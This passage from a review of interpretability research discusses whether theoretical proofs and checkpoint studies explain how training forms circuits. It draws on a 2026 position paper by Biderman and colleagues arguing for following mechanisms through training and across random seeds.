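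Several proofs described earlier have a milder version of this problem. Gonon and colleagues' theorem assumes the previous-token head, and Exoo and colleagues' theorem assumes the addition circuit, so neither component can count as a prediction about training. Nichani and colleagues' proof fixes less in advance, since data with a different dependence graph lead to a different first layer. When judging a match, it therefore helps to ask which features of the predicted circuit could have come out differently.

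Even a genuine match between a proof and the final weights may not explain how training produced those weights. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) explains the attention patterns that multi-head models learn on linear regression, and part of how the weights change late in training. But its main theorem can't explain why the key-query weights first grow, so the paper uses a smaller two-head model for that.

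### Following a mechanism through training

*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), cited earlier as *Position*, argues that researchers can be more confident in a mechanism if they have followed it through training and across different settings. It gives an example of how looking only at the finished model can mislead. Neurons that respond to a single class of input looked like natural building blocks, but later work found that they harmed performance, and then that they were left over from early training.

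Checkpoints also let researchers intervene. Biderman and colleagues describe a study in which language models suddenly developed an internal representation of syntax, and their grammatical ability then jumped. The researchers changed when the representation appeared and confirmed that it led to the jump. This intervention is much stronger evidence of a causal link than a correlation between the two would be.

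Comparing runs with different random seeds helps show how specific a description of a circuit should be. According to Biderman and colleagues, one study of language models found that the overall mechanisms stayed the same across training and model sizes while the particular components changed. A claim about one numbered neuron would then hold only for the run it came from. The same distinction applies to proofs, since a theory can be right about the computation without predicting which head performs it. The detailed training history of the circuit in *Assign and Add* comes from one run, so it can't separate the general mechanism from the details specific to that run.

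Biderman and colleagues respond to several objections to putting so much effort into training dynamics. They accept that experiments and later fixes already improve models without a theory, but argue that this approach gives little warning of failures and that fixes often don't carry over to new settings. They point out that thermodynamics and genetics also deal with random processes, and that scaling laws already predict a model's loss, in reply to critics who think networks are too complex, and training too random, for useful theory. They want the study of training to add to short-term safeguards, not replace them, which is their answer to those who think safety work can't wait for deeper understanding. They also reject the idea that automated research could replace understanding, because researchers might get better models without learning why the models fail.

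These replies make a reasonable case for the research programme, but they don't remove the ambiguity between circuits. In the example of John and Sunday, the lookup and the memory could form together in every run, and then more seeds and checkpoints would only give the same ambiguous result. Researchers would have to separate the two during training. For instance, they could vary the day in John's prompts so that the memory never becomes useful, then check whether the lookup still forms at the predicted time.
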